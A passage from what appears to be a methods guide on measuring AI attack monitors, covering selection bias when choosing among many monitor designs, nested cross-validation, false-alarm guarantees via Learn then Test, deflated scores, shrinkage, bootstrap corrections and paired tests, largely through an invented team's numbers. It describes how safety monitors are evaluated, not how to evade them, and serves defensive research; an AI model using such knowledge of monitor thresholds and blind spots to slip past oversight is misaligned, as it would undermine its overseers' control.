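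A financial analyst can use dates to identify overlapping examples. A monitor team can't rely on dates alone, so it must record where each transcript came from and then search for near-copies that can't be identified from those records. Deleting training transcripts that nearly duplicate test transcripts is the counterpart of purging. Embargoes apply more directly to live traffic, because one attacker may send variations of a prompt for days. The team could leave a gap of a week or two between the last day of training data and the first day of test data. Both precautions are based on analogies with finance rather than findings about monitors.

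If the 400 validation attacks come from only 20 templates, the detection rate is less certain than its 2.3-point standard error suggests. Splitting the data at random would hide that uncertainty without removing it.

### Nested cross-validation

A team with only 400 attacks has too few to split into four separate parts. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data by letting each part, or fold, serve as test data in turn. But if the team cross-validates 50 designs and reports the highest average, that average includes selection luck. The textbook section *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that when the choice is made outside the resampling, the resampling can't measure its effect, because it doesn't capture how the choice would vary from sample to sample.

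Nested cross-validation puts the choice inside. With five outer folds and three inner ones, the invented team would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds, keeping groups whole, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into three inner folds. Train all 50 designs on two of them, score them on the third, rotate until each inner fold has served as the test, and choose the design with the highest average.
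3. Retrain that design on everything except the outer fold set aside, and score it once on that fold.
4. Repeat the process for each of the other outer folds and average the five scores.

If the score is a detection rate, the threshold must also come from data outside the outer fold. The five rounds may produce five different designs, so the average score measures the search procedure rather than any one monitor. The team then runs the search once more on all the data to get a monitor it can deploy. The nested part takes 755 training runs, which is reasonable for linear probes but probably too many for fine-tuned language models.

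In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) argue that researchers must treat the choice of settings as part of fitting the model and repeat it for every new sample of data. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's settings to reduce its cross-validated error. On average, that error kept falling for as long as they tuned. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 rounds and then began to rise, because the later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the sample. A long search on little data can therefore produce a worse classifier as well as an inflated score.

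Cawley and Talbot also measured how much a biased evaluation can distort a comparison. On 13 benchmark data sets, three classifiers did about equally well when Cawley and Talbot chose the settings afresh for each training sample. They then evaluated one of the three with a popular shortcut, choosing settings on the first five samples and using the median values for all the samples, usually 100. Its error rate fell on 11 of the 13 data sets, by as much as 1.01 percentage points, and it now appeared significantly better than the other two.

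The shortcut of using the median settings from five searches looked better partly because some test examples had influenced those settings. But it also looked better on artificial data where no test example had been reused. The median of five searches gives steadier settings than the single search a user would run, so the score was for a better procedure than the user's. In another comparison, choosing the settings once, outside the cross-validation, made the error look lower on all 13 data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. Cawley and Talbot expect the problem to be worst when data is scarce and there are many settings to tune, as in many monitor projects.

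### A small search with a small bias

Nested cross-validation doesn't always change the result much. Cho and colleagues used it to check their choice of dimension, the number of directions in a model's activations that a probe may use. They tested ten dimensions from 1 to 16, with five outer folds and three inner ones, and compared the result with ordinary cross-validation. The AUROC from ordinary cross-validation was 0.005 higher than the nested one for Qwen2-7B (0.910 against 0.905) and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large (0.761 against 0.788, with the difference calculated before rounding).

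They conclude that choosing settings did not inflate their results. That is plausible, but the check is weaker than it looks. The ordinary score used a dimension fixed at 8, not the best of the ten, so searching over dimensions could not have inflated it. A fixed dimension can also be a poor choice, which probably explains the negative figure. In the paper's main sweep, GPT-2-Large scored 0.791 with three dimensions and only 0.741 with eight. It is unclear whether the check covered the choice of layer, because the inner folds chose both layer and dimension according to the main text, but the appendix lists only dimensions.

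A rough calculation still supports the conclusion for a search of this size. With 817 correct and 817 incorrect answers, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.008. The best of ten equally good and independent options would score about 0.012 too high on average. These ten options are far from independent, because each larger set of directions contains the smaller ones. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the expected inflation would be about 0.004. A team that tries ten similar settings on a large data set can expect a small bias, but a team that tries 50 different designs on 400 attacks can't assume the same.

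### How good is the winner, and how good is the search?

A sealed test set directly estimates how a particular monitor will perform, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to deploy it. Nested cross-validation estimates how well the monitors found by a search process will perform on average. That average matters to a team that plans to rerun its search every month as new attacks appear, and to a researcher who claims that a new way of searching for prompts produces better monitors. The score of one winning monitor, however carefully measured, is only a single draw from the search process.

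Zhang and colleagues designed a method called SIREN, short for Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN, as a less expensive way to study a procedure. It starts after the search has finished. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of examples that the search never used. It divides the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half, and measures each candidate on the scoring half. Instead of picking the top candidate outright, it gives candidate k the weight

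w_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ exp(s_l / τ),

where s_k is its score, the sum runs over the whole shortlist, and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers. The team then averages the candidates' scores on the held-out half using those weights. It repeats all this for ten random splits and averages the results.

SIREN gets a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the examples 2,000 times and measuring how much the estimate moves. An example can affect the result by changing the held-out scores or the weights, and the calculation accounts for both. The team doesn't have to rerun the search.

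The mathematical guarantee requires a fixed shortlist, a pool separate from the search data, a large number of independent examples in that pool, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top scorer outright breaks the last condition, because a tiny change in a near-tie can switch the winner. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in as few as 89.8% of cases with outright picking, compared with at least 93.7% with smooth weights.

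They tested SIREN in 176 cases, combining mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 language models, two prompt-search methods and four search budgets. They measured error mainly against the long-run average of SIREN's own weighting rule. By this measure, the top candidate's score was too high by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In 67 cases, the top score also led to the wrong conclusion about whether the search had beaten the default prompt, compared with nine cases for SIREN.

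These results favor SIREN because the reference is the quantity SIREN estimates. The researchers used a temperature of 1 for scores between 0 and 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If one monitor caught 76% of attacks and another 70%, their weights would be 51.5% and 48.5%. At that setting, SIREN estimates roughly the shortlist's average, and a team that deploys the top candidate should expect to do better.

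In the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues make the fairer comparison, judging each method against the future performance of its own rule. The top score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and each was right about the default prompt in 165 of the 176 cases. The top score did well because there were only six or ten candidates and more than 1,000 questions. Luck mattered much more in a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 examples, where the top score was 4.29 points too high, close to the five points calculated for the invented team. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, compared with about 95% for intervals centred on SIREN's estimate.

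SIREN also treats the completed search as fixed, so its interval leaves out how much the shortlist would change if the team searched again. Nested cross-validation includes that variation. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods in one configuration. Nested cross-validation, which reran the whole search 20 times, gave an accuracy of 32.4%, and SIREN gave 32.7%. They do not claim that the methods are equivalent, since nested cross-validation evaluates outright winners and SIREN evaluates a weighted mixture.

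A monitor team could use SIREN for detection rates if it fixed each candidate's threshold beforehand, since every attack would then count as either caught or missed. It could not apply the same formulas directly to AUROC, which compares pairs of examples. It should also set the temperature well below 1, so that the weights resemble its actual choice of a single monitor. For deciding whether to deploy that monitor, the sealed test set is simpler and measures the relevant quantity, which is the chosen monitor's own performance.

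### What a count of false alarms can prove

After selecting a design, the team must also select a threshold. Each threshold's measured false-alarm rate is partly luck. A team naturally takes the lowest threshold that meets its target, because it catches the most attacks. If the invented team picks the threshold that flags 30 of its 3,000 calibration cases, the true false-alarm rate will exceed 1% slightly more than half the time.

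Each monitor design needs its own alarm threshold. Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC partly because different kinds of probe score on different scales, so the same threshold means something different for each. They add that a threshold also doesn't carry over reliably from familiar to unfamiliar data.

If the threshold is fixed in advance, the binomial distribution gives exact limits on the true false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor raises 10 false alarms in 1,000 benign cases. The 95% interval runs from 0.48%, the rate at which 10 or more false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 1.83%, the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. That range is wide in practice. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the monitor catches 76% of attacks, about 14% of its alarms are real if the false-alarm rate is at the lower limit and about 4% if it is at the upper limit.

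If a monitor raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent benign cases, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is still about 0.1%. If the true rate is F, the probability of no false alarms is (1 − F)^3000, which equals 5% when F is about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this bound, so a team would need about 30,000 benign cases without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.01%.

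These limits assume that the cases are independent, which is another reason to keep track of groups. If the 3,000 cases were 300 conversations with ten near-copies of each, a perfect record would be only slightly stronger evidence than a perfect record on 300 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 1%.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) chooses among many thresholds by treating each one as a hypothesis. The developer first sets α, the highest acceptable error rate, and δ, the acceptable probability that the procedure will approve a threshold whose error rate exceeds α. For the invented monitor, α is a false-alarm rate of 1% and δ is 5%. The team lists 100 candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.

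For each threshold, the hypothesis to disprove is that the true false-alarm rate is above 1%. If k of the n benign cases set off the alarm, the p-value is

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

the probability of k or fewer false alarms when the true rate is exactly 1%. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. The team then applies a correction for multiple testing that keeps the probability of even one wrong approval at or below δ. With probability at least 95%, every approved threshold meets the 1% limit. The team may therefore choose whichever approved threshold it likes, and may even use the same data to find the one that catches the most attacks.

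The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 100 thresholds, a threshold passes only if its p-value is 0.05% or lower, which means it produces at most 13 false alarms in the 3,000 cases.

Fixed sequence testing is less wasteful. The team starts with the strictest threshold, tests it at the full 5% level, moves to the next strictest, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first unsafe one it reaches, which happens with probability at most 5%. Testing later thresholds doesn't raise this probability, because the team reaches them only if that mistake has already happened. The order must not depend on the calibration data. For a monitor, going from strictest to loosest works well because lowering the threshold can never reduce the number of false alarms.

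| Rule for the invented monitor | Most false alarms allowed in 3,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Measured rate of at most 1%, no correction | 30 |
| Fixed sequence of thresholds | 20 |
| Fixed sequence for each of 50 designs | 14 |
| Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds | 13 |

The sequence lets the team search through 100 thresholds with the same limit of 20 that applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. The third row is for a team that has no separate calibration set and must choose its design and threshold on the same benign cases. The team can run one sequence for each of the 50 designs at a level of 0.1%, and the false-alarm guarantee will hold for the winning design. It would still need to test that design's detection rate on fresh data.

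A guarantee requires a stricter threshold, which catches fewer attacks. In the invented example, the winning monitor detected 76% of attacks at a provisional threshold that flagged 30 benign cases. Its detection rate may be lower at a threshold that flags 20, and the team should report the rate at the threshold it will use. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the traffic the monitor will see, so it may no longer hold when that traffic changes.

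Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the approach on a task much like monitoring. An image classifier had to reject pictures unlike those it was trained on while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of ordinary ones. It also had to keep the error rate at or below 1% for the sets of labels it gave to accepted pictures. They used 8,000 calibration images, set δ to 10% and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits. One version of the procedure broke the limits in 10% of the splits, which is the rate δ allows, and the classifier still rejected more than 99% of the unfamiliar pictures. To enforce both limits, they took the larger of the two p-values for each setting. A monitor team could use the same method to require a false-alarm rate below 1% and a detection rate above 70%, but it would then need attacks in its calibration set.

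A cascade has several thresholds, such as one for the probe and one for the language model. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes how to use Learn then Test in this case, with each combination of thresholds as one hypothesis. Ten values for each of two thresholds make 100 combinations, which have no single natural order from strict to lenient. The team can apply the Bonferroni limit of 13 false alarms, or use a separate portion of the data to find a promising order and then test the combinations in that order on the rest.

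The choice of p-value formula greatly affects how many benign cases a team needs. The algorithm in that paper uses a general formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, exp(−2m(α − Q)²), where m is the number of cases, α is the target error rate and Q is the measured error rate, provided Q is below α. The formula is valid for many kinds of error but very weak when the target is low. With 3,000 benign cases, no false alarms and a target of 1%, it gives a p-value of 0.55, so even a perfect record would fail a test at the 5% level. The team would need about 15,000 benign cases without a false alarm to pass. With the exact binomial formula, it would need only 299, and a monitor team can always use that formula because a false alarm either happens or doesn't.

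## Estimating how much of the winning score is luck

A sealed test set gives the winning monitor a score free of selection luck, but a team can use it only once, and some teams have too few attacks to set any aside. With or without a sealed set, a team can use the per-transcript results in its trial ledger to estimate how much of the winner's validation score is luck.

### The best of N equally good designs

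Suppose a team tries N equally good designs. Each measured detection rate is the same true rate plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the standard error of a single rate. The best measured rate then exceeds the true rate by σK(N) on average, where K(N) is approximately

K(N) = (1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below with probability p. The number e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.5772.

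*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* derives this formula from extreme value theory. With 50 designs, an average of one scores above 2.05 standard errors, which is Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/50). Raising the threshold to 2.44 standard errors, which is Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(50e)), reduces that average from 1 to 1/e. Each further step of 0.39 divides it by roughly e again, so an average of about e^(−x) designs score above a threshold x steps above 2.05. If each design has only a small chance of passing the threshold, the probability that none does, and so that the best score lies below it, is close to exp(−e^(−x)). This is the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is γ, or about 0.577. The best score therefore averages 2.05 + 0.577 × 0.39, or 2.28 standard errors, and the same calculation for any N gives the formula.

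The approximation is slightly too high when N is small. The last column of the table uses the exact values. It also uses the invented team's 400 attacks, which give a σ of 2.3 percentage points at a true rate of 70%.

| Independent designs | K(N) from the formula | Exact value | Luck in the best rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 2.28 | 2.25 | 5.2 |
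| 100 | 2.53 | 2.51 | 5.7 |

Some writers use √(2 ln N) instead, but this is only an upper bound, and it gives 2.80 for 50 designs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* points out that this formula is much less accurate for very small searches. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the true value is 1.03.

### The probabilistic and deflated Sharpe ratios

Analysts in finance use K(N) to set the benchmark that a winning strategy has to beat. They also need to know how precisely they have measured the winner. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced the probabilistic Sharpe ratio for this purpose:

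PSR(SR\*) = Φ( (SR − SR\*)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1)SR²) ).

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period (per day, if the returns are daily), SR\* is the benchmark and T is the number of returns. Φ converts the winner's lead, in standard errors, into a number between 0 and 1. γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns and are unrelated to γ.

Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are. It is negative for a strategy that makes many small gains and an occasional large loss. A few years of data may contain too few of those losses, so the strategy looks more profitable and steadier than it is. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for normally distributed returns. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, which reduces confidence in the result. With normal returns the denominator is √(1 + SR²/2), which is close to 1 for daily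 data.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combined this correction with one for selection. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with the benchmark

SR₀ = √V × K(N),

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. If every strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, SR₀ is the average score of the best one.

In an example from López de Prado (2015), in *Advances in Quantitative Meta-Strategies*, an analyst runs 100 independent trials and finds a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days. The variance of the trials' annual Sharpe ratios is 0.5, and the strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The benchmark is an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.79, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90, which is below the usual standard of 0.95. The strategy would have met that standard if the analyst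 had found it after only 46 trials.

Most of the reduction comes from the number of trials. The same strategy has a probabilistic Sharpe ratio above 0.999 against a benchmark of zero. If the returns were normal but the analyst still ran 100 trials, the deflated Sharpe ratio would be 0.94.

The 0.90 means that if the true annual Sharpe ratio were 1.79, the measured one would fall below 2.5 about 90% of the time. López de Prado instead interprets it as a 90% probability that the true ratio is above zero. To calculate that probability, an analyst would also need to know how common good strategies are. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, which López de Prado later wrote with Lipton and Zoonekynd, makes the same point, listing the confusion of p-values with the probability that an investment works as one of five common errors. The paper also gives Bayesian methods for estimating the false discovery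 rate, the share of accepted strategies that have no real edge.

The deflated Sharpe ratio does flag the failure it was designed to detect. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that searches for the best trading rule on random prices. In the paper's one example run, the winning rule had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.37 and then lost money on new prices.

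### Deflating a detection rate

For monitors, the benchmark becomes the true rate of an ordinary design plus σK(N), where N comes from the trial ledger. The corrections for skewness and kurtosis are unnecessary because a monitor either catches an attack or misses it. The detection rate D therefore determines the whole distribution of results, and the standard error √(D(1 − D)/n) already reflects its shape. AUROC would need a different standard error. If the rate is close to 100% or there are only a few dozen attacks, the normal approximation breaks down and the team should use the binomial distribution directly.

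If an ordinary design in the invented example has a true rate of 70%, the benchmark for 50 independent trials is 75.2%. The winner's 76% is 0.8 points higher, or 0.37 of its own standard error, which gives a deflated score of 0.64. With eight effective trials, the benchmark is 73.3% and the deflated score is 0.89. Without correction for the search, the score would be 0.998.

These deflated scores are too strict as a test of whether luck alone could explain the result. They use the standard error of a single score, but the best of 50 scores varies only about half as much. If all 50 designs were equally good, the winner would pass the 0.95 standard in fewer than 1% of searches, rather than the 5% that a test at that level should allow.

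A team can instead directly calculate the probability that luck would produce a score as high as the winner's. A single design with a true rate of 70% has a probability p of about 0.5% of catching 304 or more of 400 attacks. The probability that at least one of N independent designs does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 20% for 50 designs and 4% for eight. With eight effective trials, luck is therefore unlikely to explain the winning score, although the winner's deflated score fell short of 0.95. For detection rates, this probability is easier to interpret than the deflated score and comes closer to answering the team's question.

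### Errors that all designs share

When fifty monitors are tested on the same attacks, luck can inflate the winning score as little as it would with eight independent monitors, because an error that all fifty share doesn't help any of them win. The shared error makes every score less accurate, but it is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them, so only the monitors' individual errors bias the winning score upward.

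If every pair of designs has errors with a correlation of ρ, the individual part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), and the average luck in the best score is

σ√(1 − ρ) × K(N).

With ρ = 0.6, the individual errors in the invented example have a standard deviation of 1.45 points instead of 2.3. Luck then adds 2.25 × 1.45, or 3.3 points, to the winning score among fifty designs, the same as among eight independent designs with the full standard error.

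The team can therefore correct for correlation either by keeping the nominal count of 50 and using the smaller spread, or by using the effective count of eight and the full standard error. Combining the effective count with the smaller spread corrects for the same correlation twice and gives only 2.1 points. This mistake is easy to make because the team sees the smaller spread. The shared error moves all 50 rates together, so their standard deviation doesn't include it. The variance V in the deflated Sharpe ratio comes from this observed spread. *What survives honest evaluation?* avoids the mistake by taking both V and the nominal number of trials from its ledger.

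Designs can also be correlated because some are near-copies of others. If the 50 designs are eight unrelated ones, each with about six minor variants, their rates still spread out by nearly the full 2.3 points, but the right count is about eight. Using the nominal count of 50 with the observed spread therefore overestimates the luck. A team that doesn't know why its designs are correlated should still use the nominal count with the observed spread, because this gives the right answer when all designs share an error and a cautious one when some are copies.

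A single bad run can dominate the observed spread. If 49 designs score around 70% and one broken design scores 20%, the standard deviation rises from 2.3 to about 7.4 points and the benchmark rises to about 86%. *What survives honest evaluation?* excludes a planted cheating strategy from its variance for a similar reason. A monitor team could leave runs that failed for an obvious technical reason out of the spread, as long as it keeps them in the ledger and explains each exclusion.

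### When some designs really are better

Deflation fits trading better than monitors. Bailey and colleagues calculate what happens when every strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero. That is a sensible starting point in a market where competitors quickly remove easy profits, though even they suspect that strategies which clearly beat the market usually combine a real insight with some overfitting. But monitor designs often differ in their true performance. For example, a probe that reads a well-chosen layer can be better than one that reads a poor layer, whatever the set of attacks.

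Real differences between designs increase the spread of their scores, but deflation treats the whole spread as luck. López de Prado warns that V increases when analysts search without a theory to guide them, which raises the benchmark. A monitor team's scores may be widely spread just because the team tried some good ideas and some bad ones.

In a second version of the invented example, the 50 designs average 68% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The deflation benchmark is 68 + 2.28 × 3.5, or about 76%. The winner only just meets it, so a team relying on deflation alone might reject the design.

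The formula from animal breeding, a form of shrinkage, instead moves the winner's measured rate back towards the average of all the designs:

expected true rate = m + h²(w − m), with h² = s² / (s² + e²).

The winner's measured rate is w, and the average measured rate of all the designs is m. The designs' true rates have variance s², and their individual errors have variance e². The share of the spread in measured rates that reflects real differences is h², which is 0 if the designs are equally good and 1 if the scores contain no individual error.

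Suppose the individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured rates have a variance of 3.5², or 12.25, of which 2², or 4, is noise. The remaining 8.25 comes from real differences, so h² is 0.67. The winner's expected true rate is 68 + 0.67 × 8, or about 73.4%. Luck therefore accounts for about 2.6 points of its score, but the design is still probably better than the 70% baseline.

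The team can estimate e² from the ledger by comparing pairs of designs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* takes half the variance of the difference between two candidates' results on a single example, averages it over the pairs and divides by the number of examples, n. For detection rates, this is approximately d/(2n), where d is the average share of attacks that only one design in a pair catches. In the invented case, a typical pair would disagree on about 32% of the 400 attacks, which gives an e of 2 points. A pair with independent errors would disagree on about 42%.

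The formula assumes that the true rates and the errors are both roughly normal, that the errors are about the same size for every design and unrelated to its quality, and that nobody used the attacks to develop the designs. A few disastrous designs violate the normality assumption. They increase the measured spread and therefore h², so the formula removes too little luck from the winner's score.

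The paper also compared the formula with held-out results, using instructions that language models had rewritten for themselves. With only 16 test items, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points. But a single run of that size gave an imprecise estimate of h², with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so shrinkage is more reliable on average than for any one winner.

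The estimate of the winner's true rate depends on the noise estimate, so it makes sense to try several noise values. In the second invented example, the winner's estimated true rate would be 74.5% with individual noise of 1.5 points and about 72.5% with 2.3 points. It drops to the baseline's 70% only if the noise reaches about 3 points. That can't happen with 400 independent attacks, whose full standard error is about 2.3 points, but it could if the attacks came from a small number of templates. Even with a correct noise estimate, the winner's true rate remains uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points and a 95% range from about 70.2% to 76.6%.

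Comparing a high-scoring design with similar ones gives a rougher check on whether its score is luck. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, tested a trading rule that compares two moving averages, varying the length of each. On a random walk, where no setting can make money on average, the Sharpe ratio jumped between neighbouring settings, and the best setting made only four trades. On simulated prices where some settings were profitable, the ratio varied smoothly and the best setting had other good ones around it. If a probe on layer 20 catches 76% of attacks and similar probes on layers 19 and 21 catch 70%, the team should suspect luck. A smooth pattern is less informative, because neighbouring probes share many errors and can all score high by luck.

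### Resampling instead of a formula

The formulas for deflation and shrinkage both need assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Xu and colleagues use a method called the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which estimates the luck by repeating the selection many times on random samples of the existing data. (Here N is the number of test examples, not the number of designs.) A monitor team would apply it as follows:

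1. Make a table with one row per attack and one column per design, and mark each attack as caught or missed.
2. Draw m rows at random, allowing repeats, where m is N^0.9 rounded down. For 400 attacks, m is 219.
3. Find the design with the highest detection rate on the drawn rows, and subtract its rate on all 400 attacks from its rate on the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and average the differences.
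5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), which is 0.74 here, because a full set of 400 attacks has less noise than a sample of 219. Subtract the result from the winner's score.

In the second invented example, the designs that win on the samples would beat their own full-set rates by about 3.7 points on average. Multiplying by 0.74 gives an adjustment of 2.7 points and a corrected rate of 73.3%, which almost matches the shrinkage result. The team doesn't have to estimate an effective number of trials, because each row contains the results of all 50 designs on the same attack, which preserves the correlations between them.

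An ordinary bootstrap would draw 400 rows and tends to underestimate the luck, because it treats every measured gap between designs as real, even the gaps that are due to luck. Drawing fewer rows adds noise, so closely matched designs change places more often, as they would on fresh attacks. Xu and colleagues prove that the correction removes the main part of the bias as the benchmark grows, provided that m/N shrinks to zero and that the models fall into groups, with exactly equal ability within each group and clear gaps between groups. At realistic sizes some bias remains. For 50 equally good designs and 400 attacks, a rough calculation suggests the method would remove about 4.1 of the 5.2 points of luck, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary bootstrap.

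The same samples show how secure the ranking is. Xu and colleagues' Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER) combines the score adjustments with each model's probability of finishing at each rank, its range of plausible ranks, and tiers of models whose ranges overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each scored 79.2%, or 78.3% after adjustment. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed model came first in 26.4%. The leading tier contained 13 of the 173 models.

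The table shows six of the 14 benchmarks. Tau2 tests AI agents on customer service, and WildBench uses requests from real users.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Adjustment to top score (points) | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
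| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

The adjustment exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and 12 had more than one model in the leading tier. The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks had the largest adjustments, even though one of them compared just seven models. A monitor team that tries only a few designs can therefore still get a badly inflated winning score if it has few attacks. The size of the lead also matters, because luck adds little to the score of a winner that is far ahead of its rivals. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have the same numbers of tasks and models, but Telecom's leader scored 98.25% and was alone in its tier.

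In Xu and colleagues' split-half check, the adjustment cut the error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They averaged the errors over 200 random splits of each benchmark, so positive and negative errors partly cancelled out. They also simulated 100 benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average before the adjustment and 0.21 points too high afterwards. But the typical size of the error in a single benchmark (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The bootstrap adjustment removes most of the upward bias, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having 500 tasks.

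Their samples also assume that tasks are independent. For SWE-bench Verified, they tried keeping the mix of software projects fixed and letting all the tasks from one project vary together. These methods gave adjustments of 1.12 to 1.20 points, a little higher than the main estimate of 0.90. They warn that other benchmarks, such as Tau2 Telecom, may be more sensitive. A monitor team whose attacks come from templates should draw whole templates instead of single attacks.

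Some monitor designs get provisional thresholds that are too low by chance, which adds a source of luck that the benchmarks don't have. To include this luck in the estimate, a team could also resample the benign transcripts and reset every threshold before picking each sample's winner. Xu and colleagues did not test this version, so a team should first try it on simulated monitors with known detection rates.

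### How many attacks a search needs

A team that hasn't started its search can use K(N) to decide how much data to collect. Bailey and colleagues do this for trading with the minimum backtest length. If a strategy has no skill, the standard error of its annual Sharpe ratio after y years is 1/√y, so the best of N such strategies has an average Sharpe ratio of K(N)/√y. To keep that average at or below a chosen level S, the analyst needs at least

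y = (K(N)/S)²

years of data. With S set to 1, this gives the limit of 45 independent strategies for five years of prices. Two years allow only about seven. Bailey and colleagues call this a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because an analyst can still overfit a longer backtest.

The equivalent for monitors is a minimum test size. The standard error of a detection rate D measured on n attacks is √(D(1 − D)/n), so keeping the average luck at or below ε requires

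n = D(1 − D) × (K(N)/ε)².

For 50 independent designs, a true detection rate of 70% and a limit of two percentage points, this is 0.21 × (2.28/0.02)², or about 2,700 attacks. The next table gives the number for other searches at the same detection rate.

| Independent designs | Luck of at most 3 points | At most 2 points | At most 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 500 | 1,100 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 600 | 1,300 | 5,200 |
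| 50 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 10,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,600 | 22,300 |

The number of attacks needed rises slowly with the number of designs but quickly as the limit on average luck tightens. Going from 50 designs to 1,000 roughly doubles it, and halving the permitted luck quadruples it. With only 400 attacks, the hypothetical team could try at most three independent designs while keeping the average luck within two points. If the errors of its 50 designs had a correlation of 0.6, the designs would count as eight independent ones, and the team would need about 1,100 attacks.

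A team testing better monitors needs fewer attacks to keep luck within the same limit. If 50 independent designs each have a true detection rate of 95%, about 600 attacks are enough to keep the luck in the winning score under two points. But two points matter more at that level, because a monitor that misses 5% of attacks would appear to miss only 3%. A team working on a strong monitor should therefore choose a tighter limit.

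These figures apply to a team that wants to trust the winner's score on the same attacks it used for choosing. If it only wants a fair score for the winner, testing it on 400 fresh attacks is enough, and the score will have no selection luck and a standard error of about 2.1 points. A larger validation set also helps the team choose a better design, but that benefit can be small. In the second invented example, increasing the validation set from 400 to 2,700 attacks would raise the chosen design's average true detection rate from 73.3% to 74.2%.

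## Testing the winner against a baseline and against its rivals

After estimating how much luck contributed to the winning score, the team still doesn't know whether the winner is better than the monitor it would replace. In the invented example, the winner caught 304 of the 400 attacks and the baseline caught 280. The team ran both monitors on the same attacks, so it can compare them one attack at a time.

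### A paired test for two monitors

| Invented results on 400 attacks | Baseline caught | Baseline missed |
|---|---|---|
| Winner caught | 262 | 42 |
| Winner missed | 18 | 78 |

The monitors agreed on 340 attacks, so those attacks don't show which is better. They disagreed on the other 60, and the winner caught 42 of those. If the monitors were equally good, each would have an even chance of catching any attack they disagreed on. The probability that the winner would catch 42 or more of the 60 would then be about 0.0013, which is the one-sided p-value of an exact McNemar test.

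A team that treated the two detection rates as separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.03. The standard error of the six-point difference would be 3.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the paired comparison. Pairing reduces the standard error because many attacks are easy for both monitors or hard for both.

The p-value of 0.0013 would be strong evidence if the team had planned to compare only these two monitors, but the team picked the winner from 50 designs. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by 50, which gives 0.067 and narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. In the earlier calculation, 50 independent designs had a 20% chance of producing a score of 304 by luck. The corrected p-value is lower than 20% because the paired test leaves out the errors that the winner and the baseline share.

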